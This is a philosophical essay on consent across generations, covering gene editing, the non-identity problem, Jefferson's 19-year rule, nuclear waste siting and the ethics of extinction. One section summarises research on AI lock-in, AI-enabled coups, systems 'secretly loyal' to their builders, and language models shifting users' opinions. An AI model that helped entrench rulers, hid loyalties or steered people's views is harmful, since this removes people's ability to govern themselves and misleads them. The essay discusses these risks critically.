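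Parents who sign a consent form for a baby still give proxy consent in the wider sense, but their consent can authorize much less than an adult patient's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* describes a set of parental rights and duties justified by the child's welfare. Parents misuse their authority if they accept a foolish operation for their baby, even though a competent adult may accept one for herself.

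We can say that He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment was wrong because it was bad for the twins, without working out what they would have consented to. Their father had HIV, but washing his sperm before fertilisation could already stop him passing it to them. The edits were not needed for this, and they carried unknown risks. Under the Belmont Report, a proxy should also be able to withdraw a subject from the research, but the twins' parents couldn't do so because the edits couldn't be undone.

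Gunderson thinks we should respect future people's moral autonomy, by which he means their ability to reason about right and wrong and act accordingly. An edit could strengthen this ability by helping a person restrain violent urges, or weaken it by deadening her empathy. The political theorist Benjamin Gregg similarly proposes that we understand human dignity as the decisional autonomy of future people, which the present generation holds in trust for them. On either approach, we have to leave future people able to choose, but we don't have to guess what they will choose.

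### Do people who can't consent have a right to be asked?

A critic of gene editing could accept much of this and still object that if future people can't consent, nobody has their permission to edit them. Gunderson replies that only people who are in some sense able to consent have a right not to be treated without consent. It isn't wrong, for example, to treat a child who can't consent. So if future people can't consent to an edit made today, they have no such right for the editor to violate.

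The treatment of infants partly supports his view. When a newborn has a blocked bowel, surgeons operate with her parents' permission, and nobody thinks they have ignored her right to be asked. But suppose a surgeon offered to sterilise a healthy baby girl so that she would never need contraception. She couldn't consent to that either, and we would be appalled if he went ahead, partly because the decision can wait 20 years, when she will be able to make it herself. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this a child's right to an open future.

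So Gunderson's claim seems right only about decisions that have to be made before a person can make them herself. The decision to edit an embryo with Tay-Sachs can't wait, because the disease will kill the child long before she is old enough to be asked. An edit for musical talent can't wait either if it only works in an embryo, but never making it does no harm. If doctors could one day make the same change safely in an adult, the case for leaving the decision to her would be even stronger.

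Infants also show that people who can't consent may be entitled to more protection than people who can. A healthy adult can volunteer for a fairly risky experiment that won't benefit her. US regulations normally allow researchers to expose a child to only a slight risk in such a study, even if her parents are willing to accept more. A developer therefore can't justify taking chances with future people's lives by arguing that they have no right to be asked.

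### People who owe their existence to the decision

The best-interests standard assumes a particular person whose interests we can consider. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) points out that many decisions change who that person will be, because each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child, and you would never have existed.

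Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* compares two medical programmes when there is only enough money for one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that will disable the child they are carrying, and give those who have it a simple treatment that prevents the disability. The second would test women before pregnancy for a different condition and advise those who have it to wait before conceiving. This condition would cause the same disability in any child they conceived now, but it always disappears within two months. Each programme would mean that 1,000 more children a year were born healthy instead of disabled.

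If the government cancels the tests given during pregnancy, 1,000 people a year can later say, "But for your decision, I would have been healthy." If it cancels the tests given before pregnancy, there are just as many disabled people, but none of them can say this, because different children would have been born if their mothers had waited to conceive. We can assume that their lives are well worth living despite the disability, so the decision wasn't worse for them. It seems wrong to cancel the pre-pregnancy tests for no good reason, yet it is hard to find anyone whom this would wrong. This is called the non-identity problem.

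Parfit is inclined to think the two programmes equally worthwhile, although he says that some people he knows don't share this intuition. He denies that an act must be worse for somebody to be wrong. Anyone who disagrees with him has to accept the odd conclusion that, even if the tests before pregnancy would help slightly more families, the government might do better to fund the other programme, because the people it helps would exist whichever programme was funded.

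Gene editing can change a particular person or determine which person comes to exist. When a doctor edits an embryo, the child who grows from it can say the doctor did something to her. When a clinic instead tests several embryos and implants one without Tay-Sachs, the healthy child is a different child from the one who would have been ill, so nobody has been cured. Ronald Dworkin put a similar problem to Habermas, about a genetic programme that determines a person's whole identity. Habermas concedes that this person couldn't complain about it on her own behalf, but says other people could still criticise it.

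Most large decisions also affect who is born. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. He asks how many of us could say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. A superintelligence would surely change people's lives more than the strike did, so within a century or two everyone alive might owe their existence to the decision to build it.

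### Being glad to be alive

Since these people would owe their lives to our decision, they might be glad that we made it. Parfit considers a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Parfit thinks it would have been better if she had waited. He adds that he could accept this even if he were her son, and that neither the son nor a mother who loves him has to regret his birth.

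The son's gladness is therefore very weak evidence about whether his mother decided well. He can be delighted to exist and still think that 14-year-olds should wait to have children. Similarly, people born after a successful launch of superintelligence might be very happy and still think that the people who launched it took an outrageous risk.

Further on in *Reasons and Persons*, which contains this chapter, Parfit gives later gladness a larger role. He is answering the claim that the girl violated her child's right to a good start in life. A man who proposes marriage has a right to privacy, but his wife doesn't wrong him by living with him, because he is glad that she does and waives the right. Parfit suggests that a person who is glad to be alive may waive a right in a similar way. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the man proposes before she moves in. If she had moved in without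 asking and he had grown fond of her, we would say that he had forgiven her, which is Gunderson's point about the thief.

Parfit also compares us to a surgeon who finds a patient unconscious and saves her from blindness but leaves a scar on her face. The surgeon doesn't violate her autonomy, because he can't ask her. We can't ask future people either. But Parfit sees a difference, because the surgeon gives his patient a benefit that makes up for the scar, while it is unclear whether we benefit people by causing them to exist. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks that even if existence is a benefit, it may be the wrong kind.

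### Gold from the sky

Shiffrin's 1999 article *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* concerns lawsuits in which a child seeks damages for having been born. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the article gives the example of Jimmy, who has a painful and untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. If harming someone means making him worse off than he would otherwise have been, it is hard to say that anyone harmed Jimmy, provided his life is worth living. Shiffrin rejects that definition and argues that pain and disability are harms in themselves, so causing someone to suffer them can harm him even if he would not otherwise have existed.

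She then distinguishes preventing a greater harm from providing a mere benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to pull him out of danger, but not to give him a better memory, even if a better memory is worth more to him than an unbroken arm.

Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island. They are already comfortable, and he cannot contact them. So he flies over the island dropping cubes of gold worth $5 million each, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may decide that $5 million was worth a broken arm, but Shiffrin thinks he can still complain and ask for compensation, because nobody had the right to make that exchange for him.

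Shiffrin thinks having a child is similar in some ways. Even a fortunate child will suffer pain, grief and eventually death, and she hasn't agreed to any of it. Her parents aren't rescuing her from anything, because she was in no danger before she existed. Shiffrin also gives reasons not to presume the child's consent. Nobody would be harmed if the child were never created, the harms of life can be severe, and she can't escape them except at a very high cost. The presumption also wouldn't be based on the child's own values, which is Gunderson's objection to hypothetical consent. Shiffrin thinks parents impose burdens on a child by creating her without her consent, and may therefore owe her more than we usually suppose, but she doesn't conclude that people should stop having children.

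One reply is that the islander was fine before the gold fell and had a right to be left alone, which the rich man could have respected by flying home. A couple who decide against having children aren't leaving anybody alone, because there is nobody there. This is a real difference, but Shiffrin can answer that she is complaining on behalf of the child who does exist and has to bear the harms.

She has a harder time explaining what parents may do to children they already have. Suppose a mother takes her six-year-old skiing. The girl would have been fine at home, is too young to give valid consent, and might break her arm. If nobody may impose a risk of harm for a mere benefit, the mother is wronging her daughter, which is hard to believe. We allow it because the risk is small, a childhood without adventures would be a poor one, and it is the mother's job to judge what is good for her daughter.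 The rule against risking harm for mere benefits therefore seems to bind strangers much more strictly than parents.

That helps parents but not AI companies. They are in the position of the rich man in the plane, and if their technology goes wrong, it could kill everyone. A company that hopes to make comfortable people richer is offering a mere benefit. If it hopes to cure fatal diseases, it can claim to be rescuing the people who have them, but it would also be putting everyone else at risk.

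### Children, descendants and people who would never exist

Critics who object on behalf of "future generations" may mean children alive today, people who will be born and have to live with the result, or people who would never exist because everyone had died. The arguments about consent apply very differently to each group.

Parents are the natural proxies for children alive today. But a parent can consent only for her own child, and she cannot withdraw that child from a risk of extinction. Under the best-interests standard, most parents would have good reason to refuse for now. In the earlier comparison of launch dates, a healthy girl could expect a longer life if the company waited ten years for the risk to fall. The parents of a dying child, however, could reasonably want an earlier launch. Habermas's rule would let a company presume a dying child's consent to a cure, but not a healthy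 child's consent to a gamble for greater wealth. Shiffrin's distinction supports much the same conclusion.

Gunderson claims that people who can't consent have no right to be asked, but that doesn't justify a company in endangering these children, who are entitled to more protection than adults. The non-identity problem doesn't justify it either, because these children exist whatever the company does. The company could in theory wait until they had all grown up and then ask them, but by then there would be more children. Waiting could still reduce the risk.

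People who will be born later can't be asked today, but what companies do today could kill some of them. Suppose a company starts a project in 2027, and in 2037 the system it has built kills everyone, including an eight-year-old girl. Parfit says that if he leaves broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later, he has harmed that child, even though she didn't exist when he left it there. The company might answer that without its project the girl's parents would never have met, so she would never have existed. But she was already eight when the company launched the system, so her existence didn't depend on the launch, and the company could have decided against it.

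The non-identity problem matters more for people born long after a successful launch. Suppose superintelligence leaves them comfortable but gives them little control over their lives. They couldn't say they would have been better off without it, because other people would have lived instead. If Parfit is right, building it could still have been the wrong choice. Gunderson would ask whether these people, however contented, could still think for themselves about right and wrong. Their approval wouldn't settle this, especially if AI systems had shaped their opinions since childhood. On Shiffrin's argument, they could complain about harms that came with their existence even if they were glad to be alive, though the argument applies first to their parents.

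If everyone dies, the people who would have lived afterwards will never be able to approve or disapprove of anything. Nobody can be their proxy, because there is no particular person whose interests a proxy could protect. Habermas says that when a doctor prevents a birth, nobody can later confirm the consent the doctor assumed. The same is true of extinction. Gunderson wants us to leave those who come after us able to act as moral agents, which gives us no guidance if nobody comes after us. Shiffrin's distinction may count slightly against the critics, since someone who never receives the mere benefit of life doesn't exist to be harmed by missing it.

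Parfit held that a choice can be wrong without being worse for anyone. On that view, extinction could be wrong because it would prevent future people from existing. The view doesn't settle whether their absence would be a loss, and consent doesn't help to settle it either. If it is wrong to prevent billions of people from ever living, it would be wrong even if everyone alive had agreed to it.

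## May one generation make choices that later ones cannot undo?

Extinction would leave nobody to object, but a technology might instead leave people alive in a world they can't change, perhaps under rulers they can't remove. Those people could object, even if it achieved nothing. Binding later generations is therefore a different wrong from killing them, and someone sure that superintelligence would never hurt anybody could still worry about it. Because of the non-identity problem, the people bound by such a decision might be unable to say that it left them worse off, but they could still ask what gave earlier people the right to decide for them.

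### Jefferson's 19 years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter sent from Paris in September 1789, Jefferson wrote that nobody seemed to have asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it did not. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it and live off it without owning it. He argued that if a man could attach his debts to his land forever, he could spend several generations' income in advance, and the land would belong to the dead.

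To work out how long a commitment may last, Jefferson first imagines a generation whose members are all born on one day, come of age at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they may take on a debt for 34 years, but at 54 only for one. Real generations overlap, so he lets a commitment last until most of the people who were adults at the start have died. He estimates that time from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gives the ages at which 23,994 people died. Assuming that the same number of people are born every year and die at the ages in the table, he calculates that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years.

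In a population of constant size, this is also when new adults begin to outnumber the surviving original ones, so most people of voting age would be living under laws they never had a chance to vote on. People live much longer now, so the same calculation would probably give more than 30 years.

Jefferson illustrates the rule with an imagined loan. Louis XV's generation borrows from the bankers of Genoa to spend on food and drink, and agrees to pay nothing for 19 years, then 12⅝% interest a year forever. Jefferson says their successors owe the bankers nothing. He applies the same limit to laws and constitutions, and says that enforcing one for more than 19 years is "an act of force, and not of right".

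Jefferson argues that letting later generations repeal a law "is not an equivalent" to having the law expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law in force after most people have turned against it. The difference matters a great deal for AI. If a parliament is deadlocked over superintelligence, companies keep their permission if it lasts until revoked, but lose it if it must be renewed.

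His rule still falls well short of individual consent. Someone who came of age the day after a vote would live under the result for 19 years without having had a say.

### Madison's reply, and Burke's partnership

Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but didn't fit "the course of human affairs". He argued that a constitution that expired every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might have no government between constitutions. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would expire with them. People would fight over the new laws, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

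Madison thought the only way to avoid this was to accept tacit assent, which he inferred whenever nobody expressly objected. He pointed out that Jefferson needed tacit assent too, because majority rule rests on everyone's earlier agreement, as Locke had also held, and most people have never expressly agreed.

Hume's example of a passenger carried aboard a ship asleep is a problem for Madison as well as for Locke. Madison can partly answer it, because if people can repeal a law and don't, their silence is some evidence that they accept it. But silence about a decision that nobody can reverse is not evidence of acceptance, because objecting would be pointless.

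Madison also defends some irrevocable commitments by arguing that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that people who enjoy the improvements can fairly be asked to pay for them. A country that borrows to fight off an invader is acting partly for people not yet born, and it may need longer to repay than the 19 years Jefferson proposed as a limit. Madison requires that the debts later people inherit not exceed what earlier people did for them.

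This test does not depend on consent, and it explains why some irreversible choices are fine. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination wiped it out in the 1970s. Later generations had no say in its eradication, but it would be strange for them to object to it.

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke describes the state as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, because its aims take many generations to achieve. He objects to treating it like a partnership to trade in "pepper and coffee", which the partners can dissolve whenever they like. Burke wanted to stop the French from tearing up what they had inherited, whereas Jefferson wanted to free them from it, so they disagree about what we owe the dead. But neither would let us use up what the unborn will need. Burke calls the living "life-renters" who mustn't lay waste to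 the estate, which is close to Jefferson's usufruct.

### Laws expire and plutonium doesn't

Some commitments are hard to repeal only because people have made them so, and they last only while enough people go along with them. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity, but Germans could still adopt a new constitution. A government can default on its debts if it is willing to accept the consequences.

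Physical changes can last whether or not later generations cooperate. A law can be written to expire after 19 years, as Jefferson proposed, but plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Other decisions could be reversed, but only with terrible harm. If a country let AI systems run its farms, hospitals and power stations for 50 years, and no person remembered how to run them, its parliament could still vote to switch the AI off, but many people might starve.

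Nuclear waste is the best-studied case of a commitment that nobody can repeal. *Intergenerational Ethical Issues and Communication Related to High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tondel and Lindahl, 2019) considers a period of 100,000 years because experts think the waste will stay toxic that long. That is more than 5,000 of Jefferson's 19-year terms. The radioactivity of waste containing a lot of uranium keeps rising for more than 100,000 years, according to *Consideration on the Intergenerational Ethics on Uranium Waste Disposal* (Yasuda, Fumoto and colleagues, 2024), so people in the distant future face a higher risk than the people who produced the waste.

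### What can a host town agree to?

The US Department of Energy now asks communities to volunteer as sites for interim storage, where spent nuclear fuel is kept until there is a permanent place for it. DOE's *Introduction to Consent-Based Siting* (2024) describes this as seeking a community's "willing and informed consent". A town can plausibly agree to that, because its residents can find out what the containers are made of, bargain over money and insist on a date for removal. But they would have to trust the government to keep to the date. It promised to start collecting spent fuel from power stations by 1998, and most of the fuel is still there.

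The government had previously tried to choose a permanent burial site without the host's agreement. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. *Risky business*, a study of the moral arguments against that decision, says that Congress forced the risk on an unwilling population in a politically weak state. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode him. The Obama administration later stopped the project, after the government had spent at least $15 billion on it.

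Paying a community to volunteer can also compromise its consent. Morgan County in Tennessee offered to host a temporary nuclear waste store when about 14% of its workers were unemployed and it was struggling with its debts. Under the Belmont Report, we would have to ask whether the money was an undue influence. But it seems patronising to deny poor people an offer because they need the money. A payment is more troubling if the recipient must give up the right to object, as the 1987 law required of states that wanted yearly payments.

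None of this helps the people who will live there in 10,000 years. The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues that present consent doesn't cover them. Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity*, complains that debates about waste concentrate on total welfare, ignore rights and pay too little attention to the conditions for proxy consent. In her earlier work on permanent burial, she considers whether present voters could act as proxies through ordinary democratic government, and gives three reasons why they can't:

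- Democratic decisions need a majority, but the two or three generations who use the electricity are a small minority of everyone the waste will affect.
- Most living people haven't agreed to permanent burial either. About 80% of Nevadans opposed the Yucca Mountain site, and later people would face a greater risk than they did.
- Following John Rawls, she says that people should put up with unjust majority decisions only if the burdens roughly even out over time. Here, one group gets the electricity and another gets the waste.

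The argument about majorities applies too broadly, because future people will outnumber us in any decision with lasting effects, even a decision to plant a forest. The Nevada poll is also weak evidence, since many of those people might have been happy to see the waste buried permanently in another state. Her point about burdens is much better, and it is close to Hansson's demand for a fair exchange of risks. People in the year 12000 can't send us anything in return.

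Shrader-Frechette would keep the waste for about a century in stores where people can monitor it and take it out again. This leaves the next few generations more choice, but they have to guard the stores and replace the containers, and if their governments collapse, this work may stop. Burial protects even people who have forgotten that the waste exists. *Reversible Experiments*, a study of geological disposal, treats retrievability and reversibility as goals that engineers can design for, so a repository need not be permanently sealed when it opens. But the irreversible decision was to produce the waste, because nobody can give later people the option of never having had it.

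Some philosophers judge waste policy without relying on consent. MacLean and Brown discuss a neutrality criterion that allows a policy if later people face no greater risk than they would have faced had we never produced the waste. The US Environmental Protection Agency was less demanding when it proposed radiation limits for Yucca Mountain in 2005. For the first 10,000 years, the repository could expose a person nearby to at most 15 millirem a year. After that, the limit rose to 350 millirem, which the agency defended by comparing it with natural background radiation. Shrader-Frechette objected that polluters could excuse almost anything by pointing out that it also happens in nature. The final 2008 rule set the later limit at 100 millirem, so people born after the first 10,000 years still get less protection.

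Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, argues that our responsibility to later people is limited because we can't foresee much of what our decisions will do to them. This seems right about blame, since nobody in 1800 was to blame for climate change. But not knowing what later people will need is a reason to leave them more choices.

The United States still has nowhere to bury its nuclear waste permanently. In January 2026 the Energy Department asked states whether they would host campuses that handle every stage of nuclear power, including waste disposal. It called these arrangements "voluntary Federal-State partnerships" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Trump Nuclear State Outreach Plan Surfaces Old Waste Hurdle*, 2026). States would get federal support in exchange for taking waste (Camacho, *After 16 years, DOE resumes search for nuclear waste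 solution*, 2026). According to a summary on an industry forum, 28 states responded and the department expects to choose sites by the end of 2026 (Marlin, *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository*, 2026). Another summary there says that over 95,000 metric tons of waste are stored at 80 sites, and that Yucca Mountain remains the only repository Congress has authorised (Marlin, *Trump’s nuclear push is reviving a moribund debate over waste*, 2026). Germany hasn't settled on a site either. Its search was still going on when Seidl, Drögemüller and colleagues described their work with a group of citizens in *A transdisciplinary approach to nuclear waste management* (2025).

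### How AI could make rulers or values permanent

Nuclear waste limits what later people can do with one piece of land. Some writers think advanced AI could fix in place the values or rulers of a whole civilisation, which they call lock-in.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill notes that values have sometimes lasted a very long time without AI. The Han dynasty made Confucianism the official philosophy of China, and it kept that position for most of the next 2,000 years. But values can change when rulers die, their heirs have ideas of their own, or outsiders invade. MacAskill worries that AI could remove these sources of change, because software can copy itself and run indefinitely. He doesn't think we should lock in our own values either, however good they seem to us, since many people in the 18th century were just as confident in theirs and saw nothing wrong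 with slavery.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how an institution could use AI to keep its values from changing. It could store a detailed digital record of those values in many copies, so that any corrupted copy could be corrected from the others. AI systems that understood the values could interpret them in new situations, and the institution could check each system against the original record for drift. If the institution also had more military and economic power than everyone else combined, no rebel or rival could overthrow it. The paper concludes that such an institution could probably last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

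That claim is only about what is technically possible. The outcome would require one institution, or several acting together, to gain overwhelming power, and governments that saw this coming would try to prevent it. It would also require AI systems to do what the institution wants. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence should worry less about a permanent dictator and more about the AI pursuing its own goals, though the result could be just as permanent.

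Seizing power might be easier than keeping it for a million years. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who wanted to take over a country have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. A leader whose AI systems did this work would need far fewer people. The systems might also be secretly loyal to whoever built them.

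A critic can object to such a regime without believing it would last trillions of years. By Jefferson's standard, a regime that nobody could remove for 60 years would be ruling people without right, and some dictators have held power for nearly that long with ordinary police. The regime's subjects would also have a complaint that Madison's accounting may not resolve. Suppose the regime gave everyone excellent medicine and plenty of food. Its founders would have done later people more material good than harm, yet those people would still have no way to govern themselves. If that loss counts as a debt, it is hard to say how much medicine would make up for it.

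A ban on superintelligence binds later people much less, because they can lift it. It can still do permanent harm to some people, such as a man who dies waiting for a cure that superintelligence might have found.

### Approval that the technology produced

People born under a locked-in regime might say they like it. We would have to decide how much their approval should count, because the AI systems they were judging might also have taught them, chosen their news and kept them company since childhood.

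Every society shapes the people who later judge it. Schools in democracies teach children to value democracy, and we don't usually dismiss the approval of the adults they become. So showing that an opinion has causes isn't enough to discount it. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggested a narrower test. If people accept a ruler's justification for his power only because that power made them accept it, their acceptance doesn't count in his favour. A democracy can mostly pass, because its citizens can read its critics, vote against the government and change what schools teach. A regime whose AI systems quietly steered every child away from doubt would fail, even if it never threatened anyone.

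If a system could get 95% approval whether it treated people well or badly, a survey showing 95% approval is no evidence of how it treats them.

Today's language models can already influence people's views in milder ways. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. This was one short task on a question that many people hadn't thought much about, so it doesn't show that a chatbot could make someone welcome a dictator. But the participants hadn't asked for the assistant's opinion, and a chatbot may have years to influence its users.

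A generation could unintentionally make choices that later ones cannot undo. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, describes a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. In records of ChatGPT use, the variety of ideas dropped after new versions came out, though a change in what people used it for could also explain the drop. If the loop is real, people's later approval of AI would be poor evidence that they should have agreed to it, because AI may have shaped their views, so the best time to ask them is before they depend on it.

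### Who can speak for later people?

Some countries have an official whose job is to speak up for future generations. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner by law in 2015. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how well they consider the long term and recommend changes. Public bodies must follow a recommendation unless they have a good reason not to or find another way of meeting its aim, and they must publish their response. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had no power to cancel a new motorway planned near Newport, but she campaigned against it, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019 because of its cost and the damage to the environment.

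A court can go further and order a legislature to change a law. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law said too little about what would happen after 2030, by which time emissions had to fall to 55% below their 1990 level. The judges reasoned that Germany could emit only a limited total amount of carbon dioxide, and that the law allowed it to emit most of that by 2030. People would then have to make such drastic cuts that almost every part of their lives could become less free. The court told parliament to fix the law, and within months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

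The German ruling concerned restrictions on people's future freedom rather than their deaths, but its reasoning could apply to AI. A law that let companies build something nobody could later control would also take away freedom that people will want in 2040. But the German judges had a constitution that requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, and an estimate of how much carbon could still be emitted. Courts have no comparable estimate of how much control over AI a country can safely lose. The successful complainants were also young people already alive who expected to live past 2030. The court said that people not yet born have no fundamental rights they can enforce, although the state has a duty to protect them.

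Shrader-Frechette wants a "public defender for the future", with a technical staff, who could challenge decisions about nuclear waste. An official like this could make developers disclose what they know and explain why a decision can't wait. Living people would still choose the official and could abolish the office. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006 and then didn't appoint another.

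None of these representatives can consent on behalf of future people. An MP's constituents can write to her, protest outside her office and vote her out, which is largely why she can claim to act for them. People born in 2150 can't do any of this to the Welsh commissioner. The commissioner also couldn't withdraw them from a risk once it had begun, as a proxy should be able to.

Someone can argue for delay without the consent of future generations, because keeping a decision open for people who might want to make it themselves takes nothing from them that would require their consent. But if the same person told a company that future generations were happy to live under its AI systems forever, it would be fair to ask how that person knew.

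## If everyone alive agreed, could they rightly risk the end of the species?

Leaving children aside for now, if every adult on Earth understood the danger and agreed to it without pressure, no adult could complain that a company or a majority had decided for her. If risking the end of humanity would still be wrong, the reason must lie outside the rights of the people who agreed.

Everyone alive might agree to have no more children, in which case they would all live out normal lives and the last person would die in about 120 years. Or they might agree to launch a superintelligence that has a 90% chance of giving them very long lives and a 10% chance of killing them all within a week. The childless case is the purer test because nobody dies early, so the only thing missing is later generations.

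### Three views of a world without people

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct, a process or event, from being extinct, the state that follows. The difference is much like that between dying and being dead. Someone may fear a painful death without minding that she will one day not exist, or she may mind both.

Hardly anyone denies that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. Philosophers disagree about whether anything else would be bad about it, and Torres sorts their answers into three groups:

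- Equivalence views hold that nothing else would be bad. Extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about.
- Further-loss views hold that the empty world would be bad as well, because of everything it would lack.
- Pro-extinctionist views hold that an empty world would be better than one with people in it, even if the way there were terrible.

If a disaster killed more and more people over a week, nearly all these philosophers would say that each death made things worse. An equivalence theorist would say that things stop getting worse once the last person has died, a further-loss theorist that they then suddenly become much worse, and a pro-extinctionist that they then improve.

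Pro-extinctionists are mostly gentler than the name suggests. David Benatar, the best known of them, accepts a "dying-extinction", where people stop having children, but rejects a "killing-extinction". He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is missing out. It is odd that the second judgment requires somebody to exist when the first doesn't. Other pro-extinctionists point to how much people suffer, including some 735 million who are malnourished, though malnutrition seems a better reason to feed people than to stop having children.

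An equivalence theorist therefore has no objection to the childless world, a further-loss theorist thinks it a tragedy, and Benatar would welcome it. The gamble is harder to judge, because if it fails, 8 billion people die early. They accepted the risk, so perhaps nobody has wronged them, but their deaths are still bad for them, just as a heart patient's death is bad for her even though she signed the form. An equivalence theorist could disagree only if the machine killed everyone painlessly and she agreed with the ancient philosopher Epicurus that death can't harm the person who dies.

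The voters would also need to know what "extinction" means. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines that killed us. Two people could vote to preserve humanity even if one of them was content for machines to replace every human being. By O'Neill's reasoning about descriptions, the other wouldn't have consented to that replacement.

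### Who would a childless world wrong?

In a 1967 article, the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we have no moral obligation to keep the species going. He was a utilitarian, but he thought something can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody. If a couple decides against having a child, there is no child who goes without a life. The same is true if every couple decides this, though on his view we may still prefer a future with people in it.

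Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can use only the last two, because for them a principle is wrong only if somebody could reasonably reject it, and neither people who are never born nor civilisation itself can do that. In her view, extinction wouldn't be wrong if it did nothing to living people that they hadn't agreed to.

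Some critics think a contractualist could allow possible people a complaint against extinction, since they stand to lose a whole life. But if a possible person can complain about extinction, she can presumably also complain when a couple who could have had her stop at two children, and most of us don't think the couple wrongs her.

A more practical difficulty is that a childless world would probably be miserable towards the end. If people stopped having children today, the youngest person alive in 2100 would be 74, with nobody younger to grow food or run hospitals. Torres also thinks that knowing the species was ending could cause a kind of despair that ordinary disasters don't, because people could no longer comfort one another by saying it isn't the end of the world. Benatar generally thinks having children is wrong, but he thinks the last generation's misery might justify having a few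 more so that the population could shrink in stages.

Adults who had agreed not to have children could be said to have accepted the end of the species, but a baby born last week couldn't. She could, however, grow up and have children herself, and a girl born today could still decide to do so in 2066, when she is 40. People could therefore withdraw from such an agreement for decades, whereas no one could withdraw after the launch of a superintelligence that turned out to be deadly.

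Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, sees a paradox in any theory that gives us duties to later people only on the assumption that they will exist. Such a theory implies that we would breach those duties by leaving later people a badly damaged planet, but not by making it uninhabitable. This is less of a problem for Narveson than it seems, because damage on that scale would also hurt people already alive, and he could condemn it for their sake. And if a generation couldn't leave its children a decent life, having none might be the right decision. Nobody accuses a couple who carry the gene for Tay-Sachs of dodging their duties when they decide against pregnancy.

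### The people who would never live

Everyone alive today will die within about 120 years, whether or not the species survives. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that these deaths alone therefore can't be what makes extinction different from an ordinary century. The important difference seems to be that other people normally outlive us, which leaves the question of why that matters.

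One reason to say no is that the people who come after us would have lives worth living. On this view, everyone's agreement would make no difference. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick found nothing obviously wrong with one person choosing celibacy, but he thought that if everyone refused to have children, it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Parfit compared peace, a disaster that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two disasters was much bigger than the difference between peace and the 99% disaster, because the survivors of the 99% disaster could rebuild, and their descendants might live on for a very long time. Most of us would probably say the difference between peace and the 99% disaster is bigger, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths.

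In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts another 10 million years with a steady population and an average life of 100 years. On that estimate, extinction would prevent about 62,500 lives for every person now alive, and even a 1 in a million chance of extinction would prevent 500 million lives on average. Some writers get far larger numbers by imagining digital people living across the galaxy, but those numbers depend almost entirely on what one is willing to imagine.

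If extra happy lives are good simply because they add to the total, they are good now too, and a couple who stop at two children seem to be withholding something valuable. But most of us think that people may decide for themselves whether to have children. We can believe this and still agree with Sidgwick. Anyone may decline to become a farmer, but if everyone declined, people would starve, and somebody would have a duty to farm. Tiarsmith compares the duty to continue the species with Kant's duty of beneficence, which requires us to help others some of the time without specifying when. With 8 billion people alive, nobody in particular has to have a baby. It is much less clear who would have to if the population fell to a few thousand.

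Mogensen also describes a view that doesn't involve counting lives. Humanity may be valuable in the way a great building or a language is, as something that already exists and deserves to be kept. We have no duty to build more cathedrals, but we would need a good reason to let the existing ones fall down. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler similarly thinks that part of valuing something is wanting it to last, and that extinction would end singing, friendship, jokes and everything else people do.

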